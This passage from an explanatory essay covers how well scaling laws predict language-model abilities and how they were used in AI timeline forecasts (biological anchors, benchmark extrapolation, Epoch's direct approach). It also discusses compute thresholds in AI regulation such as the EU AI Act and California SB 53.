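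Predicting performance on a harder task from scores on simpler tests is useful for choosing or evaluating an existing model. It is less useful before a training run, because the new model has no scores yet. A developer could estimate those scores from smaller models in the same family, but any error in the estimate would carry over to the prediction for the harder task.

### Why the forecasts fail

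Loss on the right answer depends only on that answer's probability, while a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of a few wrong answers. The next table gives an invented example with four choices.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Combined probability of the other two | 0.01 | 0.02 |
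| Right answer's share of the total | 50% | 37% |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Result | correct | wrong |

The larger model assigns the right answer five times the probability that the smaller model does, but it still gets the question wrong because it has also learned to assign an even higher probability to one of the wrong answers.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how the choice of score affects the correlation between compute and performance, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' training compute and their scores. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.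 That share fell to 40% when they scored the right answer's probability relative to the other choices, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other tests showed a similar pattern.

In 2023, Schaeffer had recommended continuous metrics such as the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. But in the newer study the Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. A forecaster would need a scaling law for those probabilities as well, and the researchers thought one might be achievable.

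In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, performance fell as models grew, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Models trained on two different datasets followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when loss was measured on web text, but one dataset appeared clearly better when loss was measured on computer code. On a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which dataset looked better. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer general ability from loss on a company's code.

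The 39% comes from one set of fairly small models, so it shouldn't be taken as the share of all abilities that are predictable. A test can also appear to have no trend because the models are too similar. Lourie and colleagues found that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend once the models covered a wider range of losses. They also said that better methods might overcome some of the difficulties. Average scores across many tests tend to follow smoother trends than scores on individual tests, so a forecaster can be more confident that a model will improve overall than that it will acquire a specific skill.

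### Do models with the same loss have the same abilities?

Lourie is also the first author of *Small-Scale Experiments*, which takes a more favourable view of loss. It relies on what it calls the perplexity-capability correspondence, the finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This is compatible with the 2025 results, because two models with a loss of 2.0 may be equally good at arithmetic even if nobody could have predicted their ability from models with a loss of 2.5.

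*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports the link between loss and performance when training text is limited. Across model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited dataset, average accuracy on five language tests followed a single curve against loss. Harder tests, including HumanEval and a set of mathematics problems, were too difficult for most of these models, so the researchers measured loss on the correct answers instead. That loss also followed a single curve, but the curve relates one kind of loss to another and does not show when the models would start solving the problems.

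Lower loss does not always mean better performance on a task. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) studied models trained on written descriptions of molecules. Loss fell with more parameters, data or compute, but performance on chemical tasks varied widely, and the researchers suggested testing each candidate model on a small sample of the actual task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a similar problem in machine translation, where loss can keep falling while the translations get worse.

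For planning, the link between loss and capability is most useful when a developer compares two designs trained on the same data. The design with the lower loss will probably be more capable. Loss is weaker evidence for comparing different companies' models, because they are trained on different data. The link also gives no evidence of what models will be able to do at a loss that none has yet reached.

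### Ord's scaling paradox

If nobody can reliably convert loss into ability, it is also hard to judge whether scaling is worth the cost. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord argued that the laws are impressively regular but describe unimpressive returns. He defined accuracy as 1 divided by loss. Under the 2020 law, loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, so the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Improving accuracy by 10% takes 6.7 times the compute, and doubling it takes about a million times.

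In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that halving the error a second time would take another millionfold increase in compute. He also argued that better algorithms do not change this pattern. If a new method cuts the compute for any given result to a third, the next improvement still requires multiplying compute by the same factor as before.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion depends on how he measures quality. If loss on text cannot fall below 1.82 nats, as in the refitted Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute will bring it from 2.5 down to 1.25. Halving the loss above this floor takes about 50 times the compute. Ord took the bend in Chinchilla's loss curve as a sign of even worse returns, but a floor alone would produce such a bend.

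Neither measure shows how useful a model is. In the ten-token example, halving the loss on the answer replaces the score with its square root, so a score of 0.11 becomes 0.33 and a score of 0.0001 becomes 0.01. Ord's figures imply that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each trained with about 70 times as much compute as the previous model. Under the 2020 law, that increase lowers loss by only 19%, but Ord agrees that each step brought a very noticeable leap. He accepts that the practical and financial benefits of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures, in which case huge increases in compute could still be worthwhile.

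Jakub Pachocki made a stronger version of this reply when he published OpenAI's losses. As loss approaches its floor, he wrote, "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence." A plausible reason is that models learn common words and simple grammar early, so the remaining loss above the floor may be concentrated in the few tokens that require knowledge or reasoning. If a tiny fall of 0.01 nats in average loss came entirely from 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would fall by a full nat on average, enough to raise the probability assigned to a correct token from 30% to 82%. Henighan and colleagues' image models, for example, kept getting better at naming objects after their loss had nearly levelled off.

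The argument is hard to test on frontier models because nobody knows how low the loss can go. A developer could also use it to excuse almost any result, by presenting a small fall in loss as a large gain in intelligence. Researchers would need to measure abilities independently at each level of loss and check whether equal reductions in loss bring increasing gains in ability.

According to Pachocki, OpenAI associates a loss of about 0.99 with fluent conversation, 0.91 with productive step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. However, he wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those losses. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and thinks OpenAI may not yet be testing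 for them. These past results therefore don't give forecasters a rule for predicting which abilities will appear at lower losses.

### Why reasoning improves without lower loss

Reasoning models create a further gap between loss and ability. Loss is measured from the probability a model gives to the next token in an existing text, without letting the model write notes first. If the text reads "17 × 24 =", the model has to predict "408" in one pass through its layers. A reasoning model can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. Each step is easier than the whole problem, and each result becomes part of the input for the next. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete ten steps correctly about 82% of the time, even if it could almost never guess the answer directly.

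Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's habit of writing out its reasoning, but it doesn't reward the model for predicting other people's text more accurately, so the model's loss need not fall. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of loss as a measure of progress, because written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss.

Pretraining still affects how much reasoning can help. In the tests that Wei and colleagues collected, asking for step-by-step reasoning beat asking for a direct answer only in LaMDA models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. OpenAI says it began training models for such reasoning because GPT-4 could use it productively. Earlier kinds of training after pretraining had added less. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored about the same on multiple-choice exams before and after training on human feedback.

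A forecaster in 2023 who knew all of OpenAI's future losses would therefore still have missed the gains from reasoning training.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tries to address this by forecasting the scores that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, once all later training is done. It fits an S-shaped upper boundary to the results of many public models and reports a calibration error of 2.2% on models outside the fit. That figure measures how well the boundary holds across a group of models, so the error for any one model can be much larger. The boundary also reflects the training methods in use at the time, so one fitted before reasoning models existed could not have shown how far they would move it.

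## How were the laws used to forecast when advanced AI would arrive?

To forecast when advanced AI will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate how much training compute it would take and when someone could afford that much. Scaling laws alone do not give the amount of compute, because nobody knows at what loss a model becomes powerful enough. Between 2020 and 2023, forecasters tried to estimate it in other ways, by comparing models with the human brain, extrapolating benchmark scores, and calculating when a judge could no longer tell a model's writing from a person's. Each method uses a scaling law at a different step, so the Chinchilla correction affected them differently.

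### Biological anchors

The most influential of these forecasts came from Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when it would become affordable to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. She assumed that running such a model would take roughly as much computation as running a human brain, then used a scaling law to estimate the cost of training it:

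training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the amount of experience a person has in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points the model has to learn from. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point.

Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and allowed for AI designs being ten times less efficient, which makes F about 10¹⁶. Judging by existing networks, a model running at that rate would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in a brain. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.

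The horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. But Cotra thought a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and it could take months of practice to tell which of two models learns faster. She therefore used short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year.

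Multiplying the central values for the short horizon gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra drew each input from a range instead, and her median came out lower, at 10³¹. She combined the three horizons with three other estimates:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability | Uses a scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | no |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | yes |
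| Human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | yes |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | yes |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | yes |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | no |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs by the age of 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and multiplies it by about 1,000 because AI systems learn less efficiently than children. Cotra then raised the estimate further, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as there are bytes of information in human DNA, 750 million. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that even this much computation would not be enough.

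Anchors that use a scaling law receive 75% of the probability. The law also magnifies errors in estimates of the brain's computing power. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to run and, with the scaling exponent α at 0.8, needs 6.3 times as many data points, so its training takes 63 times the compute.

The last step converts compute into a price and a date. Cotra used an optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, at which 10³¹ FLOP would cost $100 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. She expected the price of computing to fall tenfold every eight or nine years, cutting the cost to about $30 billion by 2050. The medium-horizon run would still cost about $90 trillion in 2050, so the forecast also depends on better algorithms and larger budgets. Cotra's median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. Her report also gave a 10% chance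 of transformative AI by 2031, according to Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*.

### How the growth of data changes the forecast

The exponent α determines how much more data a larger model needs, and Cotra had to apply it to a model over a thousand times larger than GPT-3. The table below compares her value with the exponents from the 2020 and Chinchilla laws, counting each token as one data point. Every row starts from a model with 4.4 billion parameters and 89 billion data points, where Cotra's formula happens to match the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

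| Source of the exponent | α | Data points for 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters | Training compute relative to Cotra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule for dividing compute | 0.37 | 5 trillion | 1/120 |
| 2020 rule for avoiding overfitting | 0.74 | 330 trillion | 1/2 |
| Cotra | 0.8 | 650 trillion | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 1 | 6,000 trillion | 9 |

Cotra's forecast was less sensitive to the Chinchilla correction because she had not relied on OpenAI's advice to add little data. If she had followed that advice and used an exponent of 0.37, the correction would have multiplied her estimate by about 1,100 instead of nine.

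Two days after the Chinchilla paper appeared, nostalgebraist (2022) opened a thread on the AI Alignment Forum in which forecasters discussed the consequences. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would need ten times as much compute as Cotra's exponent implied. He thought this would move her forecast a few years later, to the extent that one trusted the neural-network anchors.

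That fits a simple calculation. The medium-horizon estimate is about 10¹¹ times GPT-3's compute. If effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) triples every year, reaching it takes 23 years, and a further factor of ten takes about two more.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI progress, replied that the discovery should bring advanced AI closer, because developers now knew how to reach any level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed that it should arrive sooner in reality, but pointed out that Cotra's model would still give a later date. Because the model fixes the number of parameters at roughly brain size, it is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'", however good smaller models become. He added that Cotra's range for α had already included linear growth, which made the news less important for her forecast than he had first thought. Hilton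 doubted that Chinchilla amounted to several years of unexpected progress.

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040, according to Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The correction to α cannot explain this earlier date, because by itself it makes the date in her model later.

### Extending benchmark scores

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) took a more empirical approach than guessing that a brain-sized model would be enough. Finnveden used the results of OpenAI's eight GPT-3 models on 11 categories of benchmark, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, to estimate how much further developers would have to scale GPT-3 before it did nearly as well as possible on existing tests.

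Finnveden plotted the scores against each model's loss rather than its size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which made the small ones unusually good for their size, so a plot against size would have been misleading. He assumed that similar models with the same loss would do about equally well on the tests, and he expected small deviations to average out.

To compare categories, he put every score on a scale from random guessing to the best achievable result. On a four-choice test with a realistic maximum of 95%, for example, an accuracy of 60% is halfway between guessing and the maximum. He then fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to the scores, with the logarithm of loss on the horizontal axis. He expected the straight lines to overestimate scores near the top of the scale and thought the S-curves would more often underestimate scores.

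Finnveden used a scaling law to convert future losses into compute. Of two formulas from Kaplan and colleagues that would soon contradict each other, he chose the one for parameters and data because he expected it to hold better beyond about a trillion parameters. Under this formula, training compute grows roughly as the 1.74th power of model size, which implies an α of 0.74, close to Cotra's 0.8.

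Most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 performed roughly as expected from the smaller models' results. Near-perfect scores seemed to need at least 1,000 times more compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought developers would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times more compute, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. Finnveden lowered this cost to $10–100 billion after allowing for better software and possible data shortages, and five to ten years of cheaper hardware would lower it further to $1–10 billion.

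He expected a model at that level to be able to automate customer service and much of the work of personal and research assistants, but probably not most of the economy. The benchmarks involved short tasks and gave little evidence about long-term planning or new scientific ideas. Scores approached their maximum at a model size close to Cotra's median, which he took as some evidence that her median was about right. The agreement is weak support, since good scores on short language tests do not show that a model of that size could do everything a brain can.

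Finnveden later checked the extrapolation against new models. In 2022 he added PaLM, and in 2023 its successor PaLM-2 and GPT-4. PaLM-2 fell close to the average trend, but he had to rely on leaked figures for its size and data. For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions) | better |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | as expected |
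| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | worse |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | worse |

GPT-4's average score was on the trend. Finnveden thought this might be slightly disappointing, because OpenAI had better methods by then and should have got more from the same compute. The comparison gives only limited support for using loss to forecast average scores, because it covers just four of more than 20 benchmarks, several of them nearly saturated.

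By then Finnveden had switched to the Chinchilla formula. Its floor of 1.69 nats made its losses hard to compare with OpenAI's, so he worked out the parameters and tokens that each GPT-3 loss implied under the 2020 laws and entered them in the Chinchilla formula. Even before he added any new models, his graphs predicted faster progress, because a given loss took less compute under the new law. The same correction delayed Cotra's forecast.

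Developers have used similar methods for planning. For Llama 3, Meta's researchers predicted the loss on correct answers from training compute, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

### The direct approach

Benchmarks stop measuring progress once models reach the maximum score. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, both at Epoch, proposed a standard with no maximum, the length of text over which a model could pass for a human expert. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), they reasoned that if an expert cannot distinguish a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be able to do the work that goes into them.

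The method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of a model's loss above the floor, because it measures how easily a judge can tell the model's text from a person's.

An ideal judge trying to tell whether a person or a model wrote a passage would know the true probability of every token under both possibilities and add up the evidence token by token. If a person wrote the passage, each token adds evidence equal, on average, to the model's loss above the floor. At 0.1 nats per token, 46 tokens give 4.6 nats, which is evidence of about 100 to 1 (e^4.6) that a person wrote it. A judge who started out undecided would then be 99% sure.

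*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also explains that halving the loss above the floor doubles the number of tokens the judge needs. People need more text than an ideal judge because they miss much of the evidence. Epoch AI polled its staff on how much more, and the median answer was a factor of 53. With that factor, a model with a loss 0.1 nats above the floor could pass for human for about 2,400 tokens.

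This calculation would not have worked with the 2020 laws because they have no floor, which, as Liu notes, amounts to setting it at zero. All of a model's loss would then count as evidence that the model is an imitator. If the real floor is 1.82 nats, even a perfect imitator would have that much loss, and the calculation would wrongly imply that an ideal judge could expose it within three tokens. The Chinchilla formula avoids this error because it includes a floor.

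The table below shows the method's results with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published and with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, assuming an efficient split between parameters and data.

| Loss above the floor | Tokens, ideal judge | Tokens, human judge | Compute, published constants (FLOP) | Compute, corrected constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 | 1,200 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²³ |
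| 0.1 | 46 | 2,400 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.05 | 92 | 4,900 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.01 | 460 | 24,000 | 6 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Epoch AI estimated that an average scientific paper has 5,600 tokens. Training a model to write text of that length that passes for human would take about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the constants published in the Chinchilla paper and 7 × 10²⁶ with the corrected ones. The paper's fitting error raises the estimate about fiftyfold.

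Errors in the human inputs matter even more. If judges are ten times slower than assumed, or the model only has to sustain the imitation for a tenth of the assumed length, the required compute falls by a factor of 400,000 with the corrected constants and about three million with the published ones. Estimates by Epoch's staff ranged from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown factor and from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the necessary length. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and recording when they become 90% confident about who wrote it. Such experiments would probably improve the forecast more than a better scaling law would.

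Epoch combined these requirements with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress in an interactive model. When the model launched in May 2023, its default settings gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. After several updates, they gave a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. In those updates, Epoch changed the projections of spending and algorithmic progress and lowered the compute requirement, but kept the same scaling law. Epoch warned that these dates were not its researchers' overall view. Barnett's own estimate of the compute needed was centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

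Barnett introduced the method in a post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, and described it as an upper bound because a model can be better than people at a task without imitating them. For example, a chess program can beat every grandmaster and still play moves that no grandmaster would. Even as an upper bound, the method relies on the fitted floor being the true unpredictability of human text. A commenter objected that the floor is only the lowest loss that one kind of model can reach on one kind of data. Barnett accepted the distinction but did not think it invalidated the method.

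There is also a mathematical gap, because loss measures how much evidence a judge gets from text written by people. The average evidence per token is a different quantity when the model wrote the text, and it can be much larger. A judge might quickly identify a model that occasionally writes something no expert would, even if the model's loss is low.

### Objections to dating AI by compute

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the biological approach altogether. He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much AI will need, because AI researchers use different methods and keep changing them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had made a similar comparison decades earlier and predicted human-level AI too soon. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky thought Moravec had erred by ignoring the computation needed for training.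 Yudkowsky believed this amount lay somewhere between that used by evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that used in childhood by a learner who makes efficient use of experience. He expected new methods to bring the amount closer to the childhood figure, so that AI would arrive sooner.

Cotra's report includes training compute, so it avoids Moravec's mistake. But she puts a human childhood and early adulthood at 10²⁴ FLOP and evolution at 10⁴¹, so Yudkowsky's range covers 17 orders of magnitude, which is too wide to give a date. If he was right that new methods would move AI steadily down the range, any estimate of the compute needed based on 2020 methods would be too high.

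Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, defended the report on different grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. If a huge training run with known methods would work by 2060, a better method could only make the date earlier. This is a good answer to the complaint that methods will change, provided that the huge run would work. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that 2020 methods would succeed with no more compute than the evolution anchor required, but acknowledged that others could reasonably put it at 75%.

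Barnett and Besiroglu raised a more practical objection, that biological anchors produce a forecast for human-level AI but few predictions about earlier progress, so nobody can check the method against results. Cotra did offer a rough comparison with animals, estimating that the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. But it is not obvious how to test that comparison on a language model.

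The forecast's largest identifiable error so far lies more in its assumptions about money and technology than in those about the brain. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites an analysis which found that Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a related model, had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute. If effective compute grows threefold a year from GPT-3's level, as in the earlier example, it reaches the medium-horizon estimate in 2043. If it grows tenfold a year, it gets there in 2031. Alexander no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible and puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The underestimate supports Karnofsky's reading of the forecast as a limit on how late AI might arrive, but it does not show that a brain-sized model is the right target.

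Many forecasters do not accept the conclusions of such models even when they accept the inputs. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated several inputs to Epoch's model in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. With their numbers, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly for that probability, they said 3.75%. Either they had overlooked what their own estimates implied, or they doubted that enough compute would produce transformative AI. That doubt is about the link between scaling and ability, so more accurate price forecasts cannot settle it.

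### From loss to other measures

By 2026, leading forecasts relied less on loss than on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, how much AI speeds up programming, and developers' revenue. One reason is that, for years, developers of frontier models published too little about their losses and training compute for outsiders to extend the scaling curves. Loss also doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning and written reasoning.

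*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well models perform as agents. Some predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict an intermediate measure of general ability, either a single factor calculated from many benchmarks or an Elo rating based on people's judgements of competing answers, and then convert it into a score. These two-step methods have the same structure as Finnveden's, but their intermediate measure reflects everything developers do to a model, including training after pretraining.

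Task length also makes it easier to specify the capability being forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems can complete tasks that take a person an hour, and that this length doubles every six months. They would reach tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work, in less than four years. Requiring tasks ten times longer would delay the date by only 20 months. In the direct approach, requiring ten times more text raises the necessary compute 400,000-fold, which adds almost 12 years if effective compute triples annually.

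Coding speed-up matters because AI that helps with programming can accelerate AI research, an effect that Cotra's fixed projections of algorithmic progress left out. Revenue shows whether customers find models useful enough to pay for, and it helps determine how large a training run a company can afford. Both measures are closer than loss to the economic effects forecasters want to predict, but they are harder to interpret. Revenue can rise because a company finds more customers for the same model, and faster coding does not speed up research much if researchers still have to wait for processors to run their experiments.

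None of these trends comes with an explanation of why it should continue. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend in task length over time assumes that compute, data and methods will keep improving at their recent pace. If spending slows, the trend could slow too, and the forecaster would again need to estimate how much progress each increase in compute produces.

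## What did the laws change in AI policy?

A government writing a rule, or a group of companies agreeing on a limit, has to choose a quantity in advance and keep it for years, whereas a forecaster can switch whenever a better measure appears. The quantity has to track what a model can do, and somebody outside the company has to be able to check it. Three quantities have been used or proposed since 2020. Participants in the early debate mostly used parameter counts, legislators then settled on training compute, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit based partly on loss.

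### Policy arguments from 2020 to 2022

At first, people worried that a few companies would control the largest models for reasons that had little to do with the scaling laws. In March 2020, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI called for a national research cloud to give American universities affordable computing and access to government data. Later that year, Ahmed and Wahed described a "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) and found that large firms and elite universities had increased their share of papers at major computer science conferences since 2012.

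The laws gave people a reason to expect the divide to widen, because if loss falls predictably with compute, the organisation with the largest budget can expect to have the best model. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) added that universities could not even study some abilities, such as learning from examples in the input, which had appeared only in very large models. They cited the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider as precedents for public investment on the necessary scale.

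In the United States, a law that took effect in January 2021 set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, and two years later the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane (2022) argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that the resource should also offer controlled access to existing large models, so that researchers could study them without paying to train their own.

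Ganguli and colleagues used the scaling laws most directly. They argued that predictable loss encourages companies to keep investing, which moves the largest experiments out of universities, and that outsiders need to examine the results because models' abilities are unpredictable. Their recommendations included public compute, better methods of testing models and experiments with new forms of oversight. A year earlier, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark had urged governments to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems continuously. The case for monitoring did not depend on the scaling exponents published in 2020, since monitoring is more important when AI development is harder to forecast.

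Parameter count was the usual measure of scale in these debates because developers announced it and often kept other details private. It was already misleading before Chinchilla. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. WuDao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, so it used less computation than its parameter count suggested.

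### What changed after Chinchilla

A regulator who ranked DeepMind's models by parameter count in 2022 would have put Gopher far above Chinchilla, the better model. Even after the Chinchilla correction, parameter count would still have indicated training compute if developers had all kept to one ratio of tokens to parameters. It became a poor guide once they began using very different ratios. Two models of equal size, one trained at GPT-3's ratio and the other at Qwen3 0.6B's, would differ in training compute by a factor of about 35,000.

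Some of the policy implications were clear in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that a smaller model would be cheaper to adapt and run, that developers should pay more attention to large, high-quality datasets, and that collecting trillions of tokens raised ethical and privacy concerns. nostalgebraist argued the same year that text would become the bottleneck. A later inference was that disputes over copyright and private data might therefore limit AI development as much as the supply of processors. That inference weakened when Epoch AI raised its estimate of the available text thirtyfold. The amount of training data would also make an awkward legal threshold, because the value of data depends on its quality and how often it is repeated.

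The laws' effect on the copying of models is also mostly inferred from later events. At two bytes per parameter, Gopher takes up 560 gigabytes and needs at least seven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Chinchilla needs two. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers and reported that the 13-billion-parameter version, which takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on one processor, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Within about a week, somebody had posted the models online for anyone to download.

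In the 2021 discussion of GPT-3, participants thought a developer might have a lead of six to nine months before rivals could train their own models to reproduce its results. When a capable model fits on one processor, a regulator also has to consider who can obtain a copy. Chinchilla did not reduce the separate problem of concentrated training. It allowed developers to train a better model on a given budget, but the largest budget could still produce the strongest model, so the argument for public compute still applied.

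### Why rules settled on training compute

Training compute is a practical target for regulation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that large training runs need thousands of specialised processors, which very few companies make and which governments can detect, count and withhold. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

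*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might verify a limit on training. Processors would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could then examine a sample of processors and check whether the saved copies matched the declared run. No government operates such a system, but the proposal shows why compute appeals to people who want limits that rivals can verify.

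A developer can also estimate a run's compute in advance from the planned number of parameters and training tokens. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, which favours a trigger that applies before anyone has tested the model. They discussed 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible starting point. The table lists the main thresholds and what happened to them.

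| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main consequence | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, test, secure the model and report incidents | duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
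| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, and a cost above $100 million | safety duties before and after training | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | transparency reports, plus a published safety framework for developers with revenue above $500 million | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | safety and transparency duties similar to California's | takes effect in January 2027 |

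Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold of 10²⁵ and a fifth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold. A model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

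These rules still use parameter counts. The 2023 US order defined the models it was concerned with partly as having at least tens of billions of parameters, which would exclude Llama 3 8B however long Meta trained it. The preamble to the EU Act treats a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a broader category with lighter duties. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that switched to an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for that category, which it described as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. By C ≈ 6ND, a model of that size would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At the Chinchilla ratio, it would train on only 20 billion tokens and use less than an eight-hundredth of the threshold compute.

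### How overtraining moves a model across the line

Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, because two runs with the same compute can produce models of different quality. The table shows five hypothetical runs, with losses calculated using the refitted Chinchilla formula.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 311 billion | 5.4 trillion | 10²⁵ | 1.91 |
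| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 10²⁵ | 1.93 |
| 211 billion | 3.7 trillion | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.93 |
| 8 billion | 208 trillion | 10²⁵ | 2.00 |
| 45 billion | 850 billion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 2.00 |

A model with 8 billion parameters can reach the European threshold if its developer trains it for long enough. By the formula, it would then predict text no better than a compute-optimal model trained with less than a fortieth as much compute. In the more realistic case in the second and third rows, the 70-billion-parameter model is at the threshold, while a larger model that predicts text just as well was trained with less than half as much compute.

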